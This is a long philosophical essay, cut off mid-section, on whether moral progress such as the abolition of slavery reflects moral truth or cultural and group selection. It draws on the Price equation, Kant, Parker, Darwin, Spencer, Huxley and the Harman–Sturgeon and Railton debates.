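# Moral progress: is it guided by moral truth or by selection, and does what is valuable tend to last?

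## The question, and what truth and selection would each predict

Moral progress is moral improvement in what people believe, how they treat one another or the institutions they live under. A society that has made moral progress is morally better than it was, but it may still be fairly bad. Albersmeier (2022) notes in *The Concept of Moral Progress* that the example philosophers cite most often is the abolition of chattel slavery, the legal ownership of people, in Britain and the United States in the 1800s. Slavery had existed for millennia by then, but almost nobody defends it now.

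Why did slavery end? Perhaps people came to see that it was wrong. Perhaps societies without slaves grew richer or stronger than societies with them, and others copied them. Or perhaps it ended by chance, and slavery would be legal today if a few wars and elections had gone differently. These explanations can all be partly true, but it matters which one explains most of the change. The famous line that the arc of the moral universe bends toward justice, which goes back to the nineteenth-century minister Theodore Parker, fits the first explanation. If slavery ended mainly because societies without it were more successful, then moral change favors whatever helps societies compete, and it will favor justice only as long as justice helps them do so.

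### Whether, why, and for how long

Arguments about moral progress tend to mix three separate questions: whether there has been any, what caused it, and whether that cause will keep working.

According to *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA), judging whether there has been progress requires a standard of better and worse and evidence that events met it. Many philosophers start from a nearly uncontested judgment, such as that slavery is wrong, rather than first trying to win everyone over to a single moral theory. Utilitarians, Kantians and others endorse that judgment for their own reasons. Their agreement is evidence that it is justified, but could mislead, because the people who agree grew up in societies that abolition helped to form. This is the hindsight problem. The past will seem to lead toward our values whatever they are, because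 we judge it by the values it produced. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whom Albersmeier quotes, calls this backward-looking kind of progress "empty", since we trivially prefer the values we hold to the ones we have dropped.

Some progress has little to do with changes in values. Fewer children die than in the past, for example, but people already wanted children to live. Philosophers sometimes call such improvements "wide moral progress" and reserve "narrow moral progress" for changes in moral attitudes. The dispute about truth and selection is mostly about moral attitudes and the laws and practices that follow from them.

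Even if abolition was progress, what caused it is still an open question. A person can be certain that slavery was an abomination and also believe that it ended because it stopped being profitable. Calling abolition progress also doesn't commit anyone to a theory of what moral truth is. According to Albersmeier, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell hold that judging abolition to be progress is no more problematic than judging slavery to be wrong.

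Predicting the future is harder, because a cause that worked for two centuries may have depended on conditions that could change. If people ended slavery because they discovered that it was wrong, abolition should last as long as people remain free to inquire and argue, even if slavery became profitable again. If societies without slavery won out because they were more productive, a technology that made some new form of bondage more productive could reverse the trend. If slavery ended by luck, we can't use the record so far to predict what comes next.

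### Truth, and explanations that leave it out

People can discover that slavery is wrong only if there is a moral fact to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realists as those who hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of these claims are true. Many realists add that the truth of these claims does not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them. This stronger view is the one that matters for history, because a moral truth that shifted whenever opinion shifted could hardly have drawn opinion toward it.

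Independence from minds is hard to define because a thing can depend on minds in one way but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of cars. People design and build them, but a parked car goes on existing whatever anyone thinks about it. Similarly, suffering occurs only in minds, but a realist can hold that it is bad whether or not anybody believes so.

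Realists disagree about what sort of facts moral facts are. Naturalist realists think they are natural facts, such as facts about well-being. Non-naturalist realists think they are a separate kind of fact that no scientific method could establish. Naturalists can more easily explain how moral facts affect history. If the wrongness of slavery consists partly in the misery it inflicts, then that wrongness can help change the law, because misery can produce revolts and revolts can produce laws. Non-naturalists have to explain how people come to know facts that are not part of the natural world.

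Antirealists deny that moral truths exist independently of minds. Some, called non-cognitivists, think moral claims express attitudes rather than report facts. Others, called error theorists, think moral claims are meant to report facts but that none of them is true. It is also possible to believe that moral truths exist but that humans can't know them. In an argument about history, this view has much the same implications as antirealism, because people can't be guided by truths they can't know.

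A truth-tracking process, such as eyesight in good light, tends to produce true beliefs. A debunking explanation accounts for why people hold a belief without relying on the belief being true. For example, if my schooling would have convinced me that my country's laws are the best in the world whatever they were like, then explaining my belief by my schooling debunks it. The usual debunking argument is that a belief is unjustified if the process that explains it does not track the truth. This does not show that the belief is false, since an unjustified belief can still be true. The claim that the process does not track the truth also needs its own defense, because a process can be useful and also track the truth. Eyesight evolved because it helped animals survive, and it did so largely by showing them what was there.

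Kahane, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, points out that these arguments presuppose objectivism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on opinion. If there are no such facts, a process can't be faulted for missing them. An antirealist who debunks other people's moral beliefs therefore has to present the argument as a problem for realists, based on the realists' own assumptions.

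Both camps rely on inference to the best explanation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes as the use of explanatory reasoning to justify hypotheses. One accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals do. Albersmeier reproduces a simple version from the realist David Enoch, which says that people broadly agree on many subjects, that the best explanation is that their opinions gradually converge on objective truths, and that there are therefore such truths. Albersmeier thinks that agreement reached after a period of disagreement is more suggestive than agreement alone, because it looks more like learning. Michael Huemer's argument starts from such a change, the worldwide spread of liberal values. An inference of this kind is only as good as its comparison with rival explanations, and selection is a strong rival.

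### What it could mean for valuable things to last

People who believe in moral progress often also believe that valuable things tend to last. This belief has several versions, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The most modest version of the claim that valuable things last is that people maintain what they value. They repair temples, teach their languages to their children and defend their constitutions. This is surely true, but what people value may be worthless or bad. Those who stood to benefit from slavery, for example, maintained it for a very long time.

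A more ambitious version says that good practices help their holders survive. Philip Kitcher's account of morality, which Albersmeier summarizes, suggests how this could happen. Human groups suffer when their members fail to help one another, and Kitcher holds that people invented moral rules to repair such failures. A group with working rules could well outlast a group without them. Good practices would then help their holders survive by repairing these failures, except where a practice harms its holders more than it benefits them.

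The boldest version is that goodness itself helps to explain what exists. Philosophers call an explanation that cites a moral fact, such as "slavery ended partly because it was unjust", a moral explanation. *Moral Explanations* offers a larger example, that societies tend toward more just institutions "precisely because these institutions are just". The story about helpful rules would explain just as much if we removed the word "good" and described only who helped whom and what came of it. Anyone who makes the bolder claim has to say what their explanation would lose without the moral term. A naturalist realist can answer that the detailed description still cites justice under another name, if being just consists in treating people in certain ways, but a non-naturalist cannot give that answer.

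The belief that valuable things last is empty if "valuable" just means "what lasts". Nothing could then count against it, and for the same reason it would give no comfort to anyone who cares about justice. In his open question argument of 1903, G. E. Moore held that, for any natural property offered as a definition of "good", one can still sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good. One can certainly ask that about an institution that has stood for three thousand years. Moore's argument no longer has the authority it once had. A person can sensibly wonder whether water is really H2O, and it is, so an open question does not rule out that two terms pick out the same thing. Someone might therefore propose that to be valuable is to last, as a discovery about value rather than a definition of the word. That proposal needs evidence, and the long history of slavery is evidence against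 it.

### Selection, and everything that is not selection

Biologists have an exact way of separating selection from the other sources of change in a population. George Price, who had worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project before he took up evolutionary theory, devised it, and it applies to cultures as well as to genes. In words, the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next for two reasons: some holders multiply faster than others, and descendants differ from those they descend from. In symbols:

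$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

For moral change, let *z* be how good a society's norm is, and *w* how fast the holders of that norm multiply, with average w̄. Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between a society and its successors. The selection term, Cov(*w*,*z*), is positive when societies with better norms multiply faster and negative when they multiply more slowly. The transmission term is the one containing E, the average over all societies.

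Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the result from definitions alone. Each society has a share *q* of the population. In the next generation its successors have a share *qw*/w̄, and the value of their norm is *z* + Δ*z*. The new average is therefore the sum of *qw*(*z* + Δ*z*)/w̄ over all societies. Subtracting the old average, the sum of *qz*, gives the two terms, because E(*wz*) − w̄E(*z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*. The derivation uses no assumptions about human beings, so the equation predicts nothing. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side, and Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that.

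The equation does not supply the ranking of norms, either. Someone has to decide beforehand which norm is the better one.

In an example with invented numbers, half of all societies hold the better norm (*z* = 1) and half the worse (*z* = 0). If holders of the better norm multiply by 1.1 each generation and the rest by 1.0, the better norm's share is about 72% after ten generations. If the rates are reversed, it is about 28%. "Multiplying" can mean population growth, splitting into new societies or conquest. So far only selection is at work, and whether the better norm spreads depends on how fast its holders multiply relative to the rest.

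With the reversed rates, the better norm multiplies more slowly, but it can still gain if 5% of the worse norm's new holders convert to it in each generation. In the first generation, selection lowers the better norm's share by 2.4 percentage points (0.025 divided by 1.05) and conversion raises it by 2.6 (0.0275 divided by 1.05). If *p* is the better norm's share, selection removes 0.1*p*(1 − *p*)/w̄ in each generation and conversion adds 0.055(1 − *p*)/w̄. These are equal when 0.1*p* = 0.055, so the share settles at 55%. For other conversion rates, the share settles at eleven times the rate. A rate of 2% leaves the better norm with 22% of societies, and at rates above one eleventh, about 9.1%, the better norm takes over completely.

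| Growth per generation, better / worse norm | Conversion to the better norm | Better norm's share after ten generations | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 / 1.0 | none | 72% | nears 100% |
| 1.0 / 1.1 | none | 28% | nears 0% |
| 1.0 / 1.1 | 5% | 52% | 55% |
| 1.0 / 1.1 | 11% | 72% | nears 100% |

A historian who knew only the norms' shares would see the better norm rise from 50% to 72% in two different cases, one where selection favored it and one where selection opposed it but the conversion rate was 11%.

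Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, found the same thing in a simulation of song. He followed 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers of the previous generation, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In the first run, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners. In the second, learners chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers with complicated songs attracted the most learners, who then simplified what they had heard. Songs became simpler along almost identical curves in all three runs, even though selection consistently favored complicated songs in the third. Genes seldom behave like this. DNA is copied accurately regardless of its content, so a steady trend in a biological trait usually does indicate selection. People change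 what they learn, often in a consistent direction, so a cultural trend is much weaker evidence about its cause.

If people give up slavery because they come to see that it is wrong, that shows up in the example as conversion, which is part of the transmission term. But the 5% who convert might have heard a sound argument or effective propaganda, or noticed that their richer neighbors would trade only with countries that had freed their slaves. The number is the same in each case. Transmission, as Gardner puts it, is the name for everything that is not selection, and the term was never meant to separate good reasons for converting from bad ones.

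Finding that selection caused moral progress would not settle whether moral truth guided it either. If a norm spreads because it makes its holders cooperative, and cooperation is part of what makes it good, a naturalist realist will say that its goodness helped it spread. The selection term can also include luck, because a society that wins a war by accident counts as having multiplied. Biologists often use expected growth instead of actual growth to exclude such accidents, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the expected growth of a society with slaves.

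The line between the selection and transmission terms depends on how they are defined. Nettle counts a singer's fitness as the number of people who learn from that singer. By that count, a society that persuades its neighbors with good arguments has high fitness, and its success counts as selection. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) discusses another way to split the same total, in which the transmission term excludes growth rates. With that split, selection removes 2.3 points and conversion adds 2.5 in the first generation of the example with 5% conversion.

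Because the arithmetic does not distinguish truth from its rivals, we have to look at what makes people convert. If conversion tracks truth, it should become more common where people are well informed and free to argue, and it should happen even where converts lose money by it. Self-interest would produce converts where people gain by converting. Propaganda would produce converts to whatever view is promoted by those who control the schools and the press. The Blog of the APA describes two kinds of argument that draw on such evidence. A theory of error, in Bernard Williams's phrase, explains why people on one side of a moral disagreement went wrong. A vindicating argument tries to show that the other side formed its views in conditions that favor getting things right, such as education and material security. But schooling may make people better judges of right and wrong, or it may only teach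 them the opinions of the educated, and a table of who converted and when would look the same in either case.

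## From divine providence to natural selection, 1784 to 1903

Most eighteenth- and nineteenth-century writers who believed that history favors justice thought that something guaranteed it, so they did not ask who had changed their minds and why. Immanuel Kant relied on a purpose in nature, and Theodore Parker relied on God. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer later tried to get a similar assurance from evolution, which has no purposes, and two critics attacked the attempt in 1893 and 1903.

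### Kant: order out of rivalry

Kant begins *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) by observing that people marry for their own reasons, yet the yearly number of marriages in a large country is about as regular as the weather. He suggests that history may also follow a regular course that nobody in it intends.

Kant thinks "unsocial sociability" drives that course. People want company, but they also want everything to go their own way, so each expects resistance from the others and resists them. Vanity, greed and the lust for power then push people out of their laziness and make them develop their talents. Without rivalry, they would have stayed as good-natured as their sheep and achieved little. He compares them to trees in a forest, which grow straight because they compete for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked. Rivalry also does so much damage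 that people eventually accept laws to contain it. States go through the same process on a larger scale, as wars, armaments and debts exhaust them until they form a league that protects even its smallest member.

Kant argues more specifically that a state that neglects culture loses influence to its rivals, and that a ruler who restricts citizens' freedom harms commerce and so weakens the state. Ambitious rulers who know their own interest will therefore grant freedoms. In the Price equation, this is mostly transmission, because the same states survive and change their laws out of self-interest.

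Kant also considers something close to selection. States might collide at random, like the atoms of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, forming unions and breaking up again until by luck one arises that can maintain itself. Kant thinks such a fortunate accident could hardly occur. He is probably right about a single lucky collision, but a process that keeps its partial successes needs much less luck. If a slightly more stable state lasts longer and its neighbors copy its laws, the next improvement starts from there. Darwin worked out the equivalent idea for organisms 75 years later.

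Kant thought he could do without it because he assumed that every natural capacity of a creature is destined to develop fully. Since a single life is too short for reason to do so, he concluded that the human species must develop it over many generations. Without that assumption, the mechanism still makes sense, but its success is no longer guaranteed. Exhaustion from rivalry might lead states to form a league, but it might not. Kant concedes that under blind chance human discord could lead to "a hell of evils".

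Kant did not claim to know that history would turn out well. Kleingeld (1999), in *Kant, History, and the Idea of Moral Development*, explains that Kant treated progress as a regulative idea, an assumption that guides inquiry. He also had a moral reason to adopt it, since a duty to work for a better world makes sense only if a better world is possible. Kleingeld points out that this argument supports only the possibility of progress. Kant thought observation revealed "something, but very little" of history's path.

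The mechanism also does not make people moral by itself. Kant thought his contemporaries were civilized, perhaps too much so, but far from moral. On Kleingeld's reading, self-interest produces a fragile peace, peace makes better education possible, and educated people then come to support the peace for moral reasons. In Kant's history, therefore, people start out selfish and later discover a moral law that was always valid, but they need teachers to discover it.

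By 1798 Kant thought he had evidence that people had the moral disposition this second stage requires. In *The Contest of Faculties*, he observes that people watching the French Revolution from outside openly sympathized with the revolutionaries, although they had nothing to gain and could get into trouble for it. Because the sympathy was universal, he argues, it reveals a character that all people share, and because it was disinterested, that character must be moral. The argument would hold even if the revolution failed or was so bloody that no decent person would want to repeat it.

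Kant is already testing whether people take a side even when doing so is risky. But not everyone sympathized with the French Revolution. Edmund Burke had attacked it in 1790, and his work was widely read. People also take risks for terrible causes, so disinterestedness is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. And a single observation can't establish a trend, so Kant would have needed an earlier revolution whose onlookers cared less.

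### Parker's arc and King's

Parker, a Unitarian minister in Boston and a committed abolitionist, published his sermon *Of Justice and the Conscience* in 1853, when the abolitionist cause was doing badly. According to a speech reproduced in Bright Shiny Objects' *The Arc of Justice* (2026), the Compromise of 1850 had made it a federal crime to harbor fugitive slaves, even in free states, and hundreds of armed officers had marched one young fugitive through Boston to the wharf.

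*Does the Arc of the Universe Bend Toward Justice?* (Simon 2018) quotes Parker's famous passage in full. Parker begins, "I do not pretend to understand the moral universe". He says that the arc is long and that his "eye reaches but little ways". He admits that he cannot "calculate the curve and complete the figure by the experience of sight", but he can "divine it by conscience". He concludes, "And from what I see I am sure it bends towards justice."

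Parker bases his confidence in a curve he can't calculate partly on history. A longer extract on the quotation site QuoteWise begins with "the facts of the world", in which he sees a "continual and progressive triumph of the right". But he puts more weight on conscience. Earlier in the sermon he argues that people can learn the laws of matter only by observation, and that nobody could have known how fast bodies fall without measuring it (the figures he gives are wrong). He thinks the moral law is different because conscience perceives it directly. Conscience has to do this because history records only what people have done so far, and they are capable of better.

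Conscience might tell Parker what justice is, but he needs God to show that justice will win. In the sermon, he says that justice acts on people as gravitation acts on bodies. A person or a nation can resist it for a while, but an all-knowing and all-powerful Providence has fixed in advance how far they can stray. If a just and omnipotent God runs the moral world, then anyone who knows what is just also knows roughly where the world is going. Without God, Parker's only evidence of where it is going would be the short stretch of the curve that he can see.

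Simon describes Parker's faith as a secularized form of postmillennialism, the Christian belief that Christ will return once people have made the world better. The word "secularized" fits many of the people who quote Parker today better than it fits Parker, whose sermon relies heavily on Providence.

Parker could also draw on a more earthly argument. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) opens with an 1841 essay by Parker's neighbor Ralph Waldo Emerson, who wrote that "things refuse to be mismanaged for long". Emerson argued that a cruel government puts the governor's life in danger, taxes that are too high bring in nothing, and juries won't convict if the criminal law is too bloody. Parker repeats Emerson's remark immediately after the passage about the arc. These checks could work without God, but only against misrule that people are able to resist, and slaveholders had been suppressing resistance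 for generations. Sauer defends a modern theory of this type, in which social mechanisms push societies toward moral improvement, but he doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

The one-line version of Parker's passage, that the arc is long but bends toward justice, came later and leaves out everything he said about what he couldn't see. A 1918 anthology, *Readings From Great Authors*, printed it under Parker's name, according to the University of Oxford's *A Footnote to Truth*.

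Martin Luther King used the line in Montgomery, Alabama, on December 20, 1956, after Black residents had boycotted the city's segregated buses for a year. He told his audience that they had kept going "with the faith that as we struggle, God struggles with us" (quoted by the historian Nico Slate in AAIHS's *Hope, Faith, and Metaphor in African American History*). In a 1958 article, quoted by Leadership Reverie (2019), King put the sentence in quotation marks. Just before it, he wrote that Caesar occupied a palace and Christ a cross, but that Christ later split history in two, so that we now date even Caesar's life by him. King used the line again after the march from Selma to Montgomery on March 25, 1965 (Common Dreams, 2011), and at the National Cathedral in Washington on March 31, 1968, four days before his murder.

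King also saw God as the guarantor of progress, but he expected people to do much of the work. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), he denied that progress rolls in on "wheels of inevitability". Jeske's *Lessons from MLK on dispelling the myth of time* objects to quoting him as if justice would arrive for anyone who waited long enough. Barack Obama went further and said in 2008 that the arc bends because each of us puts our hands on it. That is good advice but no longer a prediction, because people can also bend the arc back.

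### Darwin's two claims

Charles Darwin's *The Descent of Man* (1871) explains conscience without assuming a divine law for it to perceive. Social animals have lasting instincts to stay with and help their companions, as well as short-lived urges such as hunger and fear. A social animal intelligent enough to remember what it has done will feel dissatisfied when it recalls following a passing urge over a social instinct, because the urge has faded and the instinct has not. Language then lets the group express its wishes, and praise and blame reinforce the feeling.

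But Darwin thinks other intelligent social animals could arrive at a different morality from ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he writes, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Parker thinks we perceive an eternal law through conscience, whereas Darwin thinks conscience depends on how the species has lived, so a species that had lived differently would feel just as sure of different duties.

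Darwin argues that a tribe whose members were loyal, brave, obedient and ready to sacrifice themselves for one another would defeat most other tribes, and that this "would be natural selection". Since tribes have always displaced other tribes, he concludes that the standard of morality should tend to rise.

He saw the difficulty with this. The bravest men die in battle more often than others and leave fewer children, so selection within a tribe works against them. Whether loyalty can still spread depends on the numbers. In an invented example, two tribes have 100 people each. Everyone benefits from loyal neighbors, but loyal people leave fewer children than the rest of their tribe. In tribe A, where 80 people are loyal, the loyal multiply by 1.3 per generation and the rest by 1.4. In tribe B, where only 20 are loyal, the rates are 1.0 and 1.1.

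| | Loyal, before and after | Others, before and after | Loyal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribe A | 80 → 104 | 20 → 28 | 80% → 79% |
| Tribe B | 20 → 20 | 80 → 88 | 20% → 19% |
| Both together | 100 → 124 | 100 → 116 | 50% → 52% |

The share of loyal people falls within each tribe but rises overall, because the tribe with more loyal people grows faster. Darwin's first claim is therefore coherent, but the gain won't last if the two tribes simply go on growing. Tribe A will come to make up nearly the whole population, while its own share of loyal people keeps falling. Loyalty can keep spreading only if new tribes form with different levels of loyalty, or if something reduces the disadvantage of being loyal within a tribe. Darwin suggested two things that would reduce it: people who help others tend to get help in return, and people work hard to win praise and avoid blame.

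The traits that win these contests, such as obedience and patriotism, are useful in war but can serve an unjust cause as well as a just one. The moral standard rises because some peoples displace others, and Darwin expected the "civilised races" to exterminate the "savage" ones within a few centuries. Such a process could make people kinder to their fellow tribesmen without making them kinder to anyone else.

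Darwin's second claim is that sympathy widens as small tribes unite into larger communities. He writes that people then need only simple reason to see that they should extend sympathy to their whole nation, including people they have never met. After that, only "an artificial barrier" keeps it from reaching all nations and races, and sympathy for animals comes last.

Selection between groups could widen sympathy to a whole nation, because a large united nation can beat a small divided one. It has trouble widening sympathy further. In the first claim, loyalty helps a tribe defeat its rivals, but sympathy for everyone leaves no rivals to defeat. Kindness to an enemy can harm those who show it, and kindness to a stray dog brings them little in return. Darwin says that concern for animals seems to arise "incidentally", as people's sympathies grow more tender, and that once a few people practice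 it, instruction, example and public opinion spread it. In the Price equation, this spread is transmission. The philosopher Peter Singer later called this widening of sympathy the "expanding circle".

Near the end of *The Descent of Man*, Darwin concludes that habit, reasoning, instruction and religion have advanced people's moral qualities much more than natural selection has, though he credits selection with the social instincts that morality built on. His account therefore gives little support to the view that selection explains moral progress as a whole. It doesn't give much support to the view that moral truth guides progress either, because someone who reasons that the barrier between nations is artificial may be discovering a moral fact or may only be noticing that he treats similar cases differently.

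### Spencer's equation of the evolved with the good

Parker believed that God set the standard of justice and ensured that the world would meet it. Natural selection does neither, but Spencer thought evolution could do both.

Spencer had been an optimist well before Darwin published. His *Social Statics* (1851) calls progress "not an accident, but a necessity". He came to see all evolution as a change from the simple and uniform to the complex and well coordinated, and in *The Data of Ethics* (1879) he applied the idea to conduct. As conduct evolves, he argued, creatures get better at fitting their actions to their ends. They live longer and fuller lives, then raise their offspring more successfully, and finally learn to pursue their ends without obstructing others and even while helping them. He concluded that peaceful cooperation, which people call good, is also the most evolved conduct,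 and that good conduct in general is "the relatively more evolved conduct".

Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", but his confidence in moral progress rested largely on the inheritance of acquired habits. He believed that people who practiced cooperation would pass the habit on to their children biologically, so that human nature would gradually come to fit life in society. The German biologist August Weismann was already attacking the idea that acquired habits could be inherited in the 1880s, and later biologists gave it up. Teaching can also pass cooperation on to children, but they can learn cruelty from their parents too.

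Thomas Henry Huxley, who had been Darwin's best-known defender, argued in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893) that "fittest" sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic organisms. In human affairs, the struggle for existence often rewards ruthlessness, and the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Huxley concluded that ethical progress depends on "combating" the cosmic process, with the aim of making as many people as possible fit to survive.

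Spencer complained in his letters that Huxley's view made no sense. He asked where people's moral feelings came from if not from evolution, and said Huxley seemed to be setting man against nature, as the theologians had. The complaint is partly justified, and Huxley admitted in a note to the lecture that the ethical process is strictly speaking part of evolution. But the admission does little to weaken his argument. In an introductory essay the next year he compared society to a garden. The gardener is also a product of nature, but the garden will fill with weeds if he stops working. Evolution produced both the gardener and the weeds, so their shared origin gives us no reason to prefer either.

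On Huxley's account, a society that restrains the cosmic process among its own members may still lose to rivals that don't. Huxley saw this problem and warned that self-restraint, which every society needs, could ruin one if carried too far.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objects that Spencer moves from "more evolved" to "higher" to "better" as though these meant the same thing. Moore's open question argument applies here, because it makes sense to ask whether more evolved conduct is better. He also points out that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive, and that a theory of what causes survival can't show whether the survivors are good.

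Spencer had a way to avoid the mistake Moore describes, and Moore noticed it. *The Data of Ethics* also says that conduct is good or bad according to the pleasure and pain it produces overall. On that reading, "more evolved" is a sign of goodness rather than its definition, because evolution tends to produce happiness. Spencer supported this connection by arguing that animals which enjoyed what harmed them would have died out, so the survivors must mostly enjoy what keeps them alive.

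It does turn Spencer's guarantee into a doubtful factual claim. Even if animals enjoy what keeps them alive, it doesn't follow that their lives contain more pleasure than pain, because fear, pain and hunger also keep animals alive. For human societies, Spencer needed peaceful trading nations to do better than warlike ones. Perhaps they often do, but that depends on conditions such as trade and weapons, and one could in principle check it against the historical record. Spencer made an informal check himself. *Facts and Comments* (1902), published while Britain was finishing a war in South Africa, includes his essay "Re-barbarization", about his country's return to militarism.

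## Did slavery end because it was unjust? The debate since 1977

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that we don't seem to need moral facts to explain anything we observe. If he is right, people are wrong to say that slavery ended partly because it was unjust. Several of his critics used slavery as an example.

### Harman's test and Sturgeon's reply

A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapor in which charged particles leave trails, and concludes that a proton has gone by. We need the proton to explain what the physicist thinks, because without it there would have been no trail. Someone else turns a corner, sees hoodlums burning a cat and thinks that this is wrong. To explain her reaction, we don't seem to need to assume that it really is wrong. On Harman's view, as Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) presents it, she reacts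 as she does because she believes that cruelty to animals is wrong, and that belief is enough to explain her reaction whether or not it is true.

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that if a fact is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened even if the fact had been otherwise. What the hoodlums did was wrong because it was pointlessly cruel, so to imagine that it was not wrong, we have to imagine them doing something else, such as petting the cat. The onlooker would not have condemned them for that, so by this test the wrongness is relevant to explaining the condemnation. Sturgeon thought the same was true of slavery. According to Peped's *Summary* (2015), he claimed that the American antislavery movement would have grown more slowly if slavery had been less bad.

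Harman could reply that this changes too much. We should instead imagine the burning of the cat exactly as it was, except that it isn't wrong, and ask whether the onlooker would still object. Sturgeon admits that she might. But protons fail an equally strict test. If the physicist's theory were badly mistaken and trails did not indicate protons, she would see the same trail and still think a proton had gone by. Since moral facts and protons both fail, the test gives no special reason to doubt moral facts.

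This works as a defense, but it doesn't show that wrongness causes anything. If a child with measles had no rash, she would probably have no fever either, but the rash doesn't cause the fever. Similarly, cruelty may cause outrage while wrongness merely accompanies cruelty. Sturgeon, a naturalist realist, can answer that the wrongness of burning the cat consists in its cruelty. Most of the debate that followed was about naturalist versions of realism.

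Sturgeon also held that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier slavery in Latin America, and that this helps explain why broad opposition first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and English- and French-speaking North America. Comparing places is a good way to test a moral explanation, but this comparison gives him limited support. Traders landed nearly five million Africans in Brazil and about 390,000 in mainland North America. Yet by 1860 the United States had almost four million slaves, because births there far outnumbered deaths, while in Brazil deaths outnumbered births. The British Caribbean was about as deadly as Brazil and fits his claim better. But opponents of slavery could also organize more easily in Britain than in Brazil, however bad slavery was in either place, because Britain had a fairly free press, dissenting churches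 and a habit of petitioning Parliament.

### How neglected interests could change institutions

In 1986 Peter Railton proposed a way that moral facts could affect history. He defines the morally right arrangement as the one that best serves the interests of everyone it affects, counting each person's interests equally. By interests he means what would actually be good for a person, which may differ from what the person wants, because people who have never known anything better may want very little.

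Railton compares moral explanations to the remark that a collapsed roof's rafters ought to have been two-by-eights instead of two-by-sixes. The collapse had only physical causes, the wood and the snow, but the "ought" still helps explain it, because snow destroys roofs that don't meet the standard. He thinks societies that neglect some of their members suffer in a similar way, though much less reliably.

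Suppose a society neglects the interests of its farm laborers. They have cause for discontent, though at first they may not feel it, because they have learned to expect nothing else. Their discontent may turn into unrest when they see how laborers live elsewhere, when the police weaken, or when they discover that change is possible. The laborers and their allies then press the government to give their interests more weight. If they succeed, the society's rules move closer to serving everyone equally, which is Railton's standard of rightness.

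This can start even when everyone thinks the society is just. The laborers may lose morale and stop respecting authority, and only later conclude that they have been cheated. Railton adds that rebels often have conservative aims. Long-suffering groups tend to rise up when someone takes away a customary right, and they demand its return, but the result may be a new order that gives them more than they had before.

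Railton sees three patterns in history that fit the mechanism. Moral rules have come to cover larger groups, from the tribe to the nation and, at least in theory, the whole species. People have increasingly justified moral rules by their effects on human interests instead of by divine command or codes of honor. And some rules improved much earlier than others. Almost everyone can hurt or rob almost everyone else, so nearly all societies restrict violence and theft. Masters can do far more harm to slaves than slaves can do to masters, so he expects moral views about slavery to improve late and unsteadily. He expects the same of views about caste and the subordination of women.

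The third pattern is the best evidence for Railton's mechanism, because a general improvement in people's morals would not explain why slavery outlasted so many other wrongs. Still, he knew the history before he proposed the mechanism, and he calls his accounts "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded". For the first two patterns, he also relies on the moral views of scientifically advanced societies, so the hindsight problem applies to both patterns.

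Railton expects at most an uneven trend toward including groups that can mobilize to some degree, and he rejects what he calls the "quaint idea" that the truth will come out whatever happens. In other circumstances he expects a trend toward exclusion. Slaveholders, for example, created the plantations of the New World late in history and kept them going for hundreds of years. Children and future generations can't mobilize at all, so their interests count only if other people take them up.

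A government that responds to unrest may also be responding more to power than to justice, since groups with bad causes can stir up unrest too. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it gave slaveholders £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. The roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved received no money, and most had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The law moved closer to Railton's standard, but its terms still favored the people with more influence in Parliament.

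Andrés Luco's *How Moral Facts Cause Moral Progress* (2019) gives a related account, in which moral facts are facts about which rules impartially promote well-being in a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person gains by leaving the work to others. Such facts can have ordinary causal effects because people who live under a rule feel what it does to them.

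In an invented example, ten households live behind a flood wall. Each shift of work on the wall lowers the well-being of the household that does it by 3 units and raises every household's by 1 unit, so no household gains by working alone.

| Rule | Each of three households | Each of the other seven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody works | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every household works one shift | 7 | 7 | 70 |
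| Seven households force three to work three shifts each | 0 | 9 | 63 |

If nobody is working, everyone gains by adopting the equal rule, and no one needs to protest. Forced labor is harder to end because the seven dominant households would lose 2 units each by switching, even though the equal rule produces more well-being overall. They have a selfish reason to switch only if each of them loses more than 2 units to guards, sabotage and revolts. If the other three households can't cause losses that large, change has to come from people who will accept a loss or from outsiders.

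### What "unjust" adds

In *The arc of the moral universe* (1997), the political philosopher Joshua Cohen applied this kind of reasoning to slavery in detail. He began the essay for a 1986 symposium on moral realism and took its title from Parker's image.

Cohen starts from three interests that slaves shared with everyone else: material well-being, autonomy and dignity. Slavery damaged all three, since a master could work slaves to exhaustion, sell their children and make them show deference. On his view, slavery was unjust because slaves could not have agreed to it freely, reasonably and with full information. Slaves often obeyed because they were threatened with the whip, and that isn't consent. The arrangement lasted because they had almost no power to refuse it.

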